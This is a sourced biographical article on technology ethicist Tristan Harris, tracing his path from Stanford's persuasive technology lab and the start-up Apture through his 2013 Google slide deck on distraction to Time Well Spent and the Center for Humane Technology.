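# Tristan Harris: career from Google design ethicist to AI risk advocate

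## Stanford, persuasive technology and the start-up Apture (to 2011)

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, in 2018. He became known for arguing that companies design phones and social media to capture attention, and since 2023 he has campaigned mainly on the risks of artificial intelligence. His career matters to the debate on AI because he bases his arguments about AI largely on the effects of social media, and because part of his authority comes from having worked on capturing attention himself. He studied techniques of persuasion at Stanford University and then ran a company that helped publishers keep readers on their sites longer.

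Persuasive technology is software or devices designed to change what people think or do. The psychologist B. J. Fogg coined the phrase at Stanford in the 1990s, and MIT Technology Review (2010), in an article on his teaching, added the condition that such technology works "without coercion". The attention economy is the market in which companies compete for users' time, usually to sell it to advertisers. Newspaper websites are as much a part of that market as Facebook is, and Harris first encountered it through newspapers and magazines.

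### A computer scientist interested in minds

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area with a single mother who worked as an advocate for injured workers. As a boy, he wrote simple programs for Macintosh computers and sent fan mail to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to *The Binge Breaker*, Bianca Bosker's November 2016 profile in *The Atlantic*. He also did magic tricks, and he has since traced his interest in the limits of attention to them. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) said he had performed only one or two shows.

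Harris completed a computer science degree at Stanford in 2006, though by his own account most of his classes were in symbolic systems, which suited his interest in cognition and psychology. While studying, he interned at Apple and went through the Mayfield Fellows Program, Stanford's training for students who want to start technology companies. He still mentioned the program when introducing himself on Stanford eCorner's *Panel of Young Entrepreneurs*, recorded while he was running Apture. He had left a master's degree to found the company, which is why the technology writer Om Malik called him "a Stanford dropout" in *With Apture, Hyperlinks Get Rich Media*, although he had finished his first degree.

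Accounts differ on when Harris joined Fogg's Persuasive Technology Lab. Bosker writes that Harris joined during his master's course, while Harris, in the 2017 talk, described it as part of his undergraduate years. Harris has dated the class itself to 2006, which would fit either account.

### What Fogg taught

Fogg's own pages give both 1997 and 1998 as the year he started the lab. Harris's longest description of the teaching is in *Tristan Harris — Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention* (Ferriss, 2019), the transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. Students met once a week for three hours to study only how technology can change people's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. They read Karen Pryor's book on animal training, *Don't Shoot the Dog*, and the social psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence.

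The second of these was included to teach clicker training, in which a trainer sounds a click the moment a dog does the right thing and then gives it food, so that the dog learns which action earned the reward. Bosker gives a human equivalent, in which someone posts a photo and immediately receives a "like", which may turn an occasional act into a daily one. Fogg's other lesson concerned needs that people already have. In its early days, LinkedIn showed each member a hub-and-spoke icon representing the size of their network. Fogg told Bosker that there was nothing useful to do on LinkedIn at the time, but the icon still worked because people did not want to look like losers and hurried to add contacts.

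Fogg summed up his approach as B = MAT, or behaviour equals motivation times ability times trigger. Harris explained it to Ferriss using the example of a boxing class. A person has to want to go (motivation), have gloves and clothes to hand (ability), and be prompted at that moment, such as by a ding from a phone (trigger). Because the terms multiply, the behaviour doesn't happen if any one of them is missing. The formula is useful to designers because, although motivation is hard to supply from outside, a phone can deliver a trigger at any hour.

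Harris's link to Instagram also comes from the lab. Mike Krieger, who later co-founded Instagram with Kevin Systrom, was his project partner in the class. Their project, Send the Sunshine, aimed to relieve seasonal depression. A server would store the phone numbers of two friends and track the postcode of one of them. After six days of bad weather there, it would text the other friend and ask for a photo of the sun to pass on. Harris told Ferriss that Krieger had nothing close to the idea for Instagram at that point. In the 2017 talk he went further, saying that Krieger built Instagram using many of the techniques from the class. That may be true, but it is Harris's inference about someone else's company, and he doesn't claim a part in Instagram in either account.

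Harris told Bosker that only one of the course's ten sessions addressed the ethics of these tactics. Fogg replied to her that ethics was "woven throughout" the curriculum. Harris's count fits what he told the Stanford students a year later, that ethical persuasion was discussed in the very last class of the term. In a statement from 2018 or later, reproduced in LittleSis' *Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab*, Fogg lists a 1998 paper on the ethics of persuasive technology that all his students had to read, a conference panel in 1999, a book chapter in 2002, and a 2006 video that warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about where the field was heading. He may have had critics in mind when he drew up the list, but its items are dated and can be checked. Both accounts can be accurate, since a course may have one session on ethics and a compulsory ethics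 paper. It remains in dispute whether that is enough when most of the teaching is about how to change behaviour.

In one session that stayed with Harris, a group of students imagined a profile of every person on earth that would record which kinds of appeal each of them responded to. One person might defer to Harvard's medical school, another to a particular friend, and software could then send each the message most likely to work. Harris has since said that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used personality profiles for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, became exactly this. He draws the parallel with hindsight, but the idea was in the lab at the time, because Fogg talks about the political use of "persuasion profiles" in the 2006 video. Harris's memory is less exact about Fogg's dealings with the FTC. He told Ferriss that Fogg petitioned the agency in the late 1990s, whereas Fogg, in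 *Stanford*, dates his testimony to 2006.

In 2019 Harris told Ferriss that people wrongly imagine the lab as a training ground for manipulators, and that the class kept asking how to use persuasion for good. The lab's research partly supports him. Stanford mediaX's *Persuasion Through Mobile Devices and Operant Conditioning via Interactive Technology* describes prototypes meant to get people to drink more water and sleep better. But the same project also built a way to assess how strongly digital rewards reinforce behaviour, which is obviously useful to anyone selling attention. Richard Freed, who writes about the effects of technology on children, is much more critical. In *The Dark Truth Behind the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Trial*, he calls Fogg the father of a science that the industry uses to addict children to their devices, and recalls the lab's old tagline, "Machines Designed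 to Change Humans".

### Apture

Harris and three others founded Apture in July 2007, in San Mateo, California. In the version that Malik saw at its launch, an editor or blogger marked a word in an article and attached material to it from Wikipedia, YouTube, Flickr or the site's own archive. When a reader moved the cursor over the word, a small box opened on the same page. Later, readers could highlight any phrase themselves and get a pop-up with text, pictures and video about it. SiliconANGLE's *Apture Highlights Launched to Improve Publishers' Engagement* (2010) reported that the company offered this first to publishers and then, from August 2010, as a browser plug-in that worked on any website.

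Apture's customers were mostly old, well-known news organizations. *The Washington Post* adopted Apture at launch and used it, among other things, to show a member of Congress's financial disclosures and latest votes inside a news story. The BBC, Reuters, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and some *New York Times* blogs followed, and *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* joined later.

Apture had raised a little under $1 million from investors before March 2009, when Clearstone Venture Partners led its first round of venture funding, worth $4.1 million. Walsh (2009) reported in *Text Link Startup Apture Raises $4.1 Million* that two Clearstone partners joined the board. Apture planned to give the service away to bloggers, charge large publishers, and take a share of any advertising in the pop-ups. Reporters liked the product more than the business plan. In *In-Text Media Links Service Apture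 Gets $4.1 Million Funding*, Ali wondered whether Apture was a feature rather than a company, and whether readers would tire of the pop-ups once the novelty wore off. VentureBeat remarked that the client list looked like a group of struggling media companies.

Harris told the Stanford students in 2017 that his motivation at Apture was to help people learn, and that he recruited a team of 12 with that goal. But he had to sell the product on other grounds. He gave the example of *The Economist*, which wanted to know whether Apture increased the time people spent on its website, and said everything the company did ultimately served to increase that time. As the founder, he said, he could not admit there was a gap between his goal and what he was selling.

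Reports from the time support him on the number. VentureBeat wrote in 2009 that Apture lengthened visits to the *Post*'s site. Xconomy's later article *Apture Seeks to Keep Web Readers Glued On Sites Longer* describes HotSpots, a feature that turned a phrase into a permanent link once enough readers had highlighted it. This gave visitors who might have left for a search engine another reason to stay. Apture was therefore openly selling longer visits at the time, while also promoting easier access to information. Harris talked in eWeek's *Apture Links the Web with One Click* about giving readers instant access to a nearly endless supply of information.

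It isn't clear that Apture's readers lost anything by this. They would have spent some of the extra minutes looking up the same term on Google, so a pop-up may have saved them time overall. But the publisher was paying for time on site, which doesn't show whether a reader learned anything. A reader who understood a word in five seconds and closed the page would have got what Harris wanted to provide, but one who drifted through videos for ten minutes and remembered none of them would have been worth more to *The Economist*.

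Harris has given two accounts of his conduct at Apture. Bosker reports that he insisted he had avoided persuasive tactics there. A year later, he told the Stanford students that the company had set out to use what he learned in Fogg's lab for good, and had used many small persuasive design techniques. Perhaps he meant manipulative tactics in the first account and harmless ones in the second. If so, he was relying on a distinction that his later work treats as hard to draw. The 2017 account seems safer to believe because it is less flattering to him.

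### Doubt Club and the sale to Google

Harris says that he saw the gap only when he could talk about it in private. He and some friends who also ran technology companies met one weekend for what they called Doubt Club. He explained that founders are under constant pressure to report that everything is growing, and that an admission of doubt may reach an investor or an employee. The members therefore agreed to put the group's confidentiality before any ties to investors or employees, and took turns saying what they doubted about their companies, products and lives. Of the three companies he mentions, one closed and its founder moved to Berlin. Larger firms acquired the other two, including Apture, chiefly for their staff.

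Harris drew from this the argument he has used ever since, that people can learn little about a company from its good intentions and should look at who pays it and for what. In the 2017 talk he applied the argument to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who he said faced the same dilemma with far more money at stake. The comparison is useful up to a point, since both firms were judged by a measure of attention. But Apture had a dozen employees and depended on its publishers, whereas Facebook sets its own terms with advertisers and has much more freedom to choose what it measures.

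Google confirmed the purchase on November 10, 2011. Apture told users on its homepage that it had enhanced more than a billion pages and that this was the best time to "expand our efforts" with a team that shared its vision. Google's spokesperson praised the Apture team's approach and said its expertise would complement that of the Chrome browser team. Some of the trade press accepted this explanation. Search Engine Watch's *Google Acquires Instant Search Startup Apture for Chrome* (2011) suggested that the deal might let Google put advertising on every page its users viewed.

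Harris's own account, six years later, is much bleaker. When his host at Stanford introduced him as an entrepreneur who had sold his company to Google, he corrected her, saying he had felt terrified and lost. He said Apture could have raised more money but was also looking for a buyer, and in the end "we soft landed the company at Google". He felt that he had failed, and afterwards he sought psychotherapy and went to the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert.

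The details published in 2011 fit this account better than they fit the announcement. Apture had already withdrawn its browser plug-in from the Chrome store, and its other plug-ins were to close within about a month, which does not look like an expansion of its efforts. Neither side disclosed the price, but MediaPost's *Google Buys Search Expert Apture* reported that it was generally believed to be small by Google's standards. Boulton (2011), in *Google Adds Apture For In-Page Search in Chrome*, counts 57 Google acquisitions that year by October 20, for a little over $1.4 billion. One firm accounted for $676 million of that, and the others cost about $13 million each on average. These figures suggest that such a purchase was ordinary for Google, though they do not establish what it paid for Apture.

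Apture's staff were due to join Google's Chrome team, but Harris ended up on Gmail, where in 2013 he wrote the slide deck that made him well known inside the company.

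## The 2013 presentation and the design ethicist role at Google (2011–2015)

Harris worked at Google as a product manager on Gmail, and his projects included an app named Inbox and some early ideas for automated personal assistants. Most of the design discussion he heard was about how email felt to use. In his 2017 Stanford talk, Harris recalled the team debating whether something on the screen should bounce when the user scrolled, and whether it should expand vertically or slide sideways. According to Bosker's profile in *The Atlantic*, the team spent months adjusting the app's appearance to make email more "delightful". Harris thought the team wasn't asking when email improves a person's life, even though it was better placed than anyone to do so.

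Harris often gives the example of whether a phone should buzz every time an email arrives. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), a podcast interview, he described an engineer walking over and suggesting it as if it were a trivial choice. Harris pictured phones going off during dinners and dates all over the world. In a plainer version he gave PBS NewsHour in January 2017, such questions came up in conversation. The scene with the engineer may have gained detail over the years, but the question itself appears almost word for word in the slides he wrote in 2013.

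Harris told PBS that nobody on the Gmail team asked how to addict people to email, and Bosker notes that increasing the time people spent on Gmail was never an explicit goal. His complaint was that a designer could settle a small matter of convenience in an afternoon and, because of Gmail's scale, interrupt people billions of times.

After about a year at Google, Harris was burnt out and planned to leave. First he put his concerns into a slide deck, working on it for a couple of hours every night, as he says in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). In February 2013 he sent the deck, titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", to some friends at the company, though he thought Google might fire him for it.

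### Five vulnerabilities

The psychologist Paul Marsden later published a transcript of the slides in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris began by claiming that time is all people have and that inboxes and feeds take up hours of it. He then wrote that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook, mostly white men aged 25 to 35 living in San Francisco, had more influence than any such group before them over how millions of people spent their attention. He still uses a version of that sentence, with larger numbers. By the end of 2017 he was speaking of 50 designers and two billion people.

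Harris argued in the deck that users do not always make their own choices, because a product can exploit certain psychological weaknesses and lead people to act on impulse against their better judgement. He named five of these weaknesses and proposed a remedy for each.

Harris described a problem he called bad forecasting, in which people misjudge how long something will take. When Facebook notifies a user that a friend has tagged them in a photo, it appears to offer a glance at the photo. Harris thought the honest question would be whether the user wanted to stop what they were doing and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. By the same reasoning, someone who shares an article is asking some 26 friends to spend ten minutes each on it, or more than four hours in total. He suggested that products should help people foresee, before they tap, how much time something will take.

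Intermittent variable rewards come unpredictably, as from a slot machine, and so encourage repeated checking. In the clicker training Harris had studied at Stanford, by contrast, the reward is predictable. Someone who pulls down on an inbox to load new mail may get a message from a friend, an advertisement, or nothing, and the uncertainty makes them pull again. Harris called products that work this way "attention casinos" and asked designers to keep such rewards to a minimum.

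This became the best-known of the five, and the history of the pull-down gesture partly supports it. For the *Guardian* article *'Our minds can be hijacked'*, Lewis (2017) interviewed Loren Brichter, who devised the gesture in 2009 because he couldn't find room in his app for a refresh button. Brichter never meant it to be addictive, but he agreed completely with the comparison to a slot machine. He was also puzzled that the gesture had lasted, since apps can now load new material on their own. Harris's claims about intent are less well supported. He told PBS that Twitter makes users wait two or three seconds to see how many notifications they have in order to build anticipation. He offered no evidence that this was the reason for the pause, and an app may simply take that long to load.

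Nir Eyal, who teaches companies to build habit-forming products, rejects the whole complaint. He told Bosker that asking designers to avoid these techniques amounts to asking them not to make products fun. That is a fair objection to a ban on every unpredictable pleasure, since people also enjoy not knowing how a novel will end. It is less convincing for email, which few people open for fun. But email also complicates Harris's argument, because the unpredictability comes from the senders, not Google's designers. Google could still change the timing. If an app delivers messages in a batch at set hours, people gain nothing by checking in between, and the deck recommended batching.

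The next human weakness the deck described was loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain, which Harris treated as the fear of missing out. In the deck's example, people keep checking because any message might tell them that a nuclear bomb has gone off over their house, though it is far more likely to be a kitten on rollerblades. Harris wanted products to give users confidence that they could disconnect without missing anything important. The deck did not explain how, but he later demonstrated a hypothetical "focus mode" for Gmail that held back all but emergency messages until the user finished a task.

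On fast and slow thinking, Harris argued that people decide differently when they pause, and that smooth design removes the pause. People scroll to the next item in a feed before they have decided to keep reading. He proposed leaving a little friction in, and took the model from Google's own kitchens, where the company kept unhealthy snacks in jars and slightly out of sight. Bosker mentions a Google experiment in which employees ate fewer M&Ms after the company moved them from clear to opaque containers. Adding friction is the most practical of Harris's five remedies, because a designer can easily add a step to an app.

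The presentation's last topic was stress. Harris wrote that people stop breathing when they read email, an effect known as "email apnea", and that their hearts speed up while the liver releases glucose and cholesterol into the blood. He wrote that all this happens between the first email and the tenth, and that people in this state give in to urges more easily. He presented these effects as true of everyone who opens an inbox, which is a broad claim for a slide. He asked for designs that produce calmer states of mind but did not describe such a design.

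### Why he thought Google could act

Harris did not expect companies to drop these techniques voluntarily. Products compete for the same hours, so a company that removes an effective trick loses users' time to rivals that keep it, and every company looks for better tricks. Harris called this an arms race and a tragedy of the commons, in which companies deplete a shared resource, in this case silence and the ability to think, because each gains by taking more.

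From this he concluded that change "can only happen top-down", from institutions large enough to set standards for millions of people. He wrote that, as a former entrepreneur, he knew small start-ups could not do it. Google could, because it set the rules for notifications on more than half of the world's mobile phones and by his count shaped over 11 billion interruptions a day.

Harris's argument also depended on his claim that Google had "fortunate incentives", because size alone doesn't get a company out of an arms race. He reasoned that Google's main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives, so it could take less of their time without hurting that business. This was the weakest step in the deck, and one of his own examples counts against it. To illustrate bad forecasting, he had described someone who accepts an invitation to watch a related video and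 is still awake on YouTube, which Google owns, at three in the morning. In 2016 he acknowledged to Bosker that YouTube benefits from keeping people at their screens.

His requests were mild by comparison. He wanted Google to send fewer interruptions, hold back unimportant ones, gather notifications into digests by default and move temptations further away from people trying to work. He also proposed a team to set standards for design ethics, like the one that had standardized the look of Google's products. The journalist Casey Newton observes in *Google's new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation* (2018) that Harris mostly asked for more thought and did not recommend particular features. Harris did mock up a news page from *The Verge* announcing that Google had formed a team to fight distraction.

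### How far the slides spread

The deck spread quickly inside Google, but the figures vary, even among Harris's own accounts. The latest of his accounts in the table comes from an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

| Account | First recipients | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bosker, 2016 | 10 | More than 5,000 employees |
| Lewis, 2017 | 10 | Some 5,000 employees |
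| Harris at Stanford, 2017 | About 10 | 150 at once the next morning, 450 later that day |
| Newton, 2018 | About 10 | Tens of thousands of employees eventually |
| *The Social Dilemma*, 2020 | 15 to 20 | About 400 at once |
| The Diary Of A CEO, 2025 | About 50 | Up to 150 at once, then about 500 |
| The Singju Post, 2026 | 50 | 150 at once, then 500 |

Harris most likely sent the slides to ten people, since all the earliest accounts agree on that number. The later figure of 50 looks like ordinary forgetting, because it makes the slides' spread less remarkable and so doesn't flatter him. The totals for how many people saw the slides can also be reconciled, since Bosker describes how far they went at first, while Newton, who spoke to former employees, counts everyone who eventually saw them.

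Bosker says the presentation had 144 slides, Newton says 141, and Harris said "130-something" in 2025. There was probably more than one version. In the text that Marsden transcribed, Harris invites readers to join a group called "Attention-respectful Googlers", which already had more than 1,500 members. He is unlikely to have written that line before he sent the deck to ten friends.

Harris says that people told Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about the slides in three separate meetings on the day they spread. His word is the only evidence for this, and in the documentary he says he only learned of the meetings afterwards. Bosker reports that Page discussed the slides with Harris in a meeting a year later. Both accounts can be true, but if they are, Page took a year to talk to Harris, which suggests he did not think the matter very urgent.

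Employees seem to have taken it more seriously. People from across the company wrote to Harris to agree, some worried about their own children. Mamie Rheingold, who organized a question-and-answer session with him at headquarters, told Bosker that he had started an open conversation. Newton's sources said colleagues kept citing the slides for years when they opposed features designed to hold users' attention.

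### Design ethicist

Harris stayed at Google in a new role. Lewis writes that senior executives "rewarded" him with the post of design ethicist and product philosopher, and TechTarget's *Confronting big tech's role in digital addiction and digital wellness* says that Google promoted him. Harris gave a more modest account in 2017. He said that an executive who had seen the slides generously offered him "a little corner" of his lab in New York to study ethical design, and that he chose the title of design ethicist himself. Google declined to comment to Bosker and Newton. Harris's version is more believable because he had little reason to play the job down.

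Harris has been introduced to audiences by the title "design ethicist" ever since. He had no power to pass judgement on Google's products, though the title suggests that Google had appointed him to do so. He told Lewis that he had no support structure and that the role was marginal, though it let him "sit in a corner and think and read and understand".

In that reading, he tried to map every way of manipulating a person, such as through the wish to belong or the fear of missing out. He also asked what would make persuasion ethical, and who could say which ends were good for someone else. His cases came largely from other companies. He studied how LinkedIn enlarges its network by using people's sense that they owe each other a response, and how Snapchat's Snapstreaks feature keeps teenagers in near-constant contact. He also looked at how Netflix and YouTube start the next video automatically,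 so that viewers keep watching unless they decide to stop. According to B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People's Minds*, he also helped to invent and promote new designs, but the accounts of his time at Google don't name any that the company adopted while he held the post.

Chris Messina, a designer at Google in those years, told Bosker that little changed after the slides came out. There were "a lot of head nods, and then people go back to work". He told Newton this was because Google's leaders were preoccupied with Facebook in 2013 and were two years into building Google+, a social network meant to compete with it. Harris was asking them to take less of people's time and had nothing to offer that would help them beat Facebook.

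Harris blames "inertia". Teams had product plans to follow, and fixing things that were plainly broken came before rethinking whole services. He also told Bosker that some colleagues mistakenly thought he simply wanted fewer notifications. This was an understandable mistake, since reducing the number of interruptions was the first proposal on his list. At a conference some years later, he described a more basic obstacle. Whenever Google considered making it easier for people to step away, someone feared that Facebook would take the time they freed up. "They are not bad people, it's just they are caught," he said. Google was in the same arms race his slides had described. It did build several of his suggestions into Android in 2018, more than two years after he left.

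Bosker dates Harris's departure from Google to December 2015. Newton and a later Deutsche Telekom biography both give 2016, and a departure around the turn of the year would explain the difference. Harris has also been imprecise about his time in the post. In a 2016 essay quoted in Pilerats' *Defending A Billion People's Minds From Getting Hijacked*, he claimed three years as Google's design ethicist, slightly longer than the time between the 2013 slides and his departure. In 2026 he placed the job in "2012, 2013", which is too early.

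Harris has been more consistent about why he left. He had made little progress in changing Google from the inside and wanted to press for change across the industry. When Bosker asked whether he felt guilty about working there, he said no, because Google's control of Gmail, Android and Chrome made it the "first line of defense".

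## Time Well Spent, the Center for Humane Technology and The Social Dilemma (2014–2022)

Harris began campaigning in public while he still worked at Google. His campaign, Time Well Spent, called for judging products by whether users value the time they spend on them, rather than by how much time they spend. In Data & Society's *An Ethical Attention Economy*, a talk from his years as design ethicist, he proposed an equivalent of the organic food movement for technology, with a rating to replace "time spent" as the measure of success. The campaign had little organization behind it. Harris was its only employee and paid for it himself, according to Bosker, and his colleague Max Stossel told the Garrison Institute that it was "just a group of people around a movement".

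### An organic label for software

Much of the thinking behind the campaign came from Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of Couchsurfing, a website travellers use to stay in strangers' homes. In an open letter to Facebook, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)* (2018), Edelman says he coined "time well spent" in a conversation with Harris in 2013, and that Harris turned the idea into a movement. James Williams, another Google employee, also co-founded the campaign.

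Couchsurfing gave the group its model for measuring success. The company estimated how many hours a host and guest had spent together and how good those hours had been, then subtracted the time they had spent on the website. The result was the net hours that would not have existed without the service. This measure counts browsing time against the service, whereas a company that sells advertising earns money from it. But the measure suits Couchsurfing unusually well, because its users meet in person and can say afterwards how it went, while someone who has read a news feed for an hour has nothing so definite to report.

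Harris wanted to ask users anyway. He experimented with software that would record how many hours a person spent on each app in a week and then ask which of them had been worthwhile. The answers could feed a public ranking to shame the makers of apps that people used heavily but regretted using. Edelman released a similar tool for websites, called Hindsight.

The certification would work like the LEED seal for green buildings. Harris's early candidates included Pocket, which saves articles for later, and f.lux, which tints screens at night to protect sleep. He was also drafting a "Hippocratic oath" for designers, a code of conduct against exploiting users' psychological weaknesses. Software designers, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose for misconduct, so the oath would have depended on conscience and reputation.

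The comparison with organic food has a more serious problem. A shopper can buy organic carrots whatever the neighbours eat, but a social network is only useful if other people are on it, and a label can't do much about that. Harris himself described this dependence on other users in a December 2020 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media companies*. He said a teenager who deletes Instagram will be left out because everyone else at school still uses it.

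Harris also expected the better software to cost money at first. He asked Bosker whether people would pay $7 a month for a Facebook built to help them live their lives, and he admitted that this would create "a new inequality". He hoped prices would fall as they had for organic produce, which Walmart now stocks. Harris wanted to make users angry enough to demand change, while Edelman thought companies would give way once engineers were embarrassed to work for them.

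### The thousand people behind the screen

Harris reached a wider public in May 2016 with an essay, *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*, that listed ten "hijacks". Several came from his 2013 slides, but the first was newer. In it, Harris argued that whoever writes a menu controls the choice, because people compare the options in front of them and forget to ask what is missing. Fortune (2016) called the essay much more scandalous than that month's dispute over political bias at Facebook, but observed that it had drawn less attention.

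In April 2017 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Harris, and the same month he gave a TED talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*. He asked the audience to imagine a control room where a hundred people at dials shape the thoughts of a billion others. To illustrate the companies' arms race for attention, he said that Netflix and then Facebook had to copy automatic playback from YouTube.

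Harris asked for three changes. People should accept that others can persuade them without their noticing, companies should answer to users for how they persuade them, and designers should help people do what they set out to do. When a friend cancels dinner, for example, Facebook could help the user find someone else to see that evening. He also proposed that persuasion is ethical only when the persuader's goals match those of the person being persuaded. This test is clear, but someone has to decide what the user's goals are, and Facebook could say that people show their goals by what they click. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised a version of this objection with Harris, asking what was wrong with a world more interesting than ever. Harris replied that even a perfect recommendation doesn't account for a person's limits, such as the need to sleep.

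Nir Eyal, the consultant on habit-forming products, objected more broadly, telling Bosker that every older generation complains that a new medium is melting children's brains, and that people then adapt. In the same article, Harris said that talk of personal responsibility ignores the "thousand people on the other side of the screen" whose job is to break down that responsibility. In his later TED talk, he lowered the number to a hundred engineers but improved the argument. He said that teenagers in the 1970s also gossiped for hours by telephone, but no team of engineers was studying their psychology and redesigning the telephone to keep them talking.

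Harris's reply is stronger against Eyal's confidence that people will adapt than against his historical argument. Television producers studied their audiences too, and Wiblin pointed out that they put cliffhangers before the advertisements. But an app's owner can test changes on millions of people and respond when users find a defence. Wiblin had adapted as Eyal predicts, by blocking his feeds and not knowing his own passwords. He suspected this worked only because few others did it, and he had already noticed Reddit pushing people from the browser, where he could block things, to its app. Harris compared relying on such defences to building a nuclear plant in a town and telling residents to buy their own hazmat suits.

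### Zuckerberg borrows the phrase

On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook would focus on bringing people closer together to help make sure that time on Facebook was "time well spent". In April, a photographer caught the same words in Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. Newton (2018) wrote in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate* that Facebook had co-opted the idea. Zuckerberg used the phrase to mean that research should show people valuing their time on Facebook and feeling better afterwards. Harris wanted companies to stop counting comments and shares and to measure what they contributed to people's lives. Although these aims overlap, Harris went on NBC the week of the announcement and called Facebook "a living, breathing crime scene".

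Zuckerberg said Facebook's changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, Nieman Lab reported. That was about 5 percent of the total, but less than a minute and a half for each of its 2.2 billion users. *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself* (2018), an essay by Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, argued that even this reduction was good for business. Facebook keeps a score of how close any two users are, which helps it choose posts and target advertisements, and messages between friends improve that score more than viral videos do. Facebook's revenue in the next quarter was $11.97 billion, nearly $600 million above Wall Street's estimates. The result shows that Facebook could afford the drop in use, though it doesn't prove that profit was the motive.

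Harris later said the change had made politics on Facebook worse. The new ranking favoured posts likely to set off discussion among friends of friends. He told Wiblin he had heard that European parties had complained of losing views for their policy papers while their divisive posts did better. Internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, recorded the same complaint.

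Edelman's open letter replying to Zuckerberg shows a disagreement inside the campaign. Harris blamed advertising, but Edelman thought a well-meaning team with no advertisers would still struggle, because software restricts people more tightly than law or custom does. A teenager can defy a dress code by wearing odd socks, but nobody can use Twitter in a way its code does not allow. When the permitted actions don't suit someone's values, such as honesty or attentiveness to friends, those values become harder to live by. One of Harris's own examples supports Edelman. Netflix relies on subscriptions, yet it plays the next episode automatically, so ending advertising would not by itself end the competition for time.

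### Screen-time tools and who can take credit

Google announced its Digital Wellbeing tools in May 2018 and Apple announced Screen Time in June. Both let people see how long they spend in each app and set limits. Facebook and Instagram followed on August 1 with their own time counters. Harris spoke at a conference in San Francisco that day and did not mention Facebook's release. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018) concluded that a social movement had become a marketing strategy.

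Some evidence suggests that limits can work. In a randomized experiment published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let some participants set daily limits on their apps. Participants given this option cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 percent. The effect of Apple's and Google's tools could well be smaller, because the researchers used their own app and their volunteers may have been keener to cut down than the average phone owner.

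Harris told Wiblin that his movement had convinced Apple's designers to put Screen Time on more than a billion devices, though he called the feature a "tiny, tiny, tiny baby step". Apple had other reasons to act. In January 2018 two of its investors, Jana Partners and the pension fund for California's teachers, had publicly urged it to help parents limit children's phone use. Apple also earns its money mainly from selling devices, so it gave up little by helping people use them less. Harris's influence is better documented at Google, where colleagues kept citing his slides.

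Edelman makes a larger claim on his Alignment Forum profile, that his survey measures led directly to changes in how Facebook ranked its News Feed and Apple its App Store. He may be right, but this is his own account. Zuckerberg's borrowing of the phrase is certain, because he published it.

### The Center for Humane Technology

In February 2018 Harris turned the campaign into the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit he founded with Aza Raskin, the designer who had invented infinite scroll, and Randima Fernando, who had run a nonprofit that taught mindfulness in schools. The profile on the Alignment Forum also lists Edelman as a co-founder, on the grounds that CHT was Time Well Spent under a new name, but CHT lists him only as a co-founder of Time Well Spent. CHT's advisers included Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, and Justin Rosenstein, who had helped build the "like"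 button.

Its first large project was Truth About Tech, a campaign in American schools against efforts to capture children's attention, run with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. Common Sense put in $7 million, CHT added money it raised, and partners including the television providers Comcast and DirecTV donated media and airtime worth $50 million.

Tarnoff and Weigel thought CHT's approach suited the industry too well. CHT advised people to turn their screens grey and charge their phones outside the bedroom, and urged designers to be more compassionate, while a few corporations continued to own the networks. Tarnoff and Weigel wanted antitrust action, taxes and public or cooperative ownership. They also objected to treating heavy use as an illness, since an autistic child, for example, may look at a screen because it makes a crowded room bearable. Their criticism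 of CHT's remedies was fair in 2018, but it is less fair to Harris's later proposals, which included forcing large platforms to change how they make money. He never took up public ownership, though, and in 2020 he was still suggesting that Apple and Google act as "regulators of the attention economy" through their app stores.

Maria Farrell, who had long worked with digital rights groups, objected to the attention given to tech executives who turn against their old employers. In *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020), she compared them to the prodigal son, who comes home to a feast while his hard-working brother gets nothing, and named Harris as an example. She wished him well, but wanted to hear more from people such as Nighat Dad, who defends women's freedom of expression online in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who had worked on technology and human rights for over 20 years. She argued that if insiders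 get the book deals and funding, there is little reward for refusing the job in the first place. A critic in The Society Pages similarly invited CHT to work with groups already active on the attention economy.

Farrell also complained that these converts don't admit to having hurt people. Harris fits this description only partly. He felt no guilt about Google, but he had objected from the inside before such criticism was fashionable, and he has been frank about Apture. But her point about attention doesn't depend on his sincerity, and he doesn't seem to have answered it directly. When he told Wiblin that he had been one of "probably five people" speaking out before the film, he was counting insiders.

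### Human downgrading and Congress

By 2019 Harris's phrases about attention had become clichés, as the article *Tech is "Downgrading Humans"* observed, and he wanted a name for a larger problem. In April CHT gathered more than three hundred people from the industry in a San Francisco concert hall. Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019) lists co-founders of Apple, Pinterest and Craigslist among the attendees. Harris introduced the term "human downgrading" for shorter attention spans, isolation, addiction, polarization and the loss of shared facts, all of which he attributed to competition for attention.

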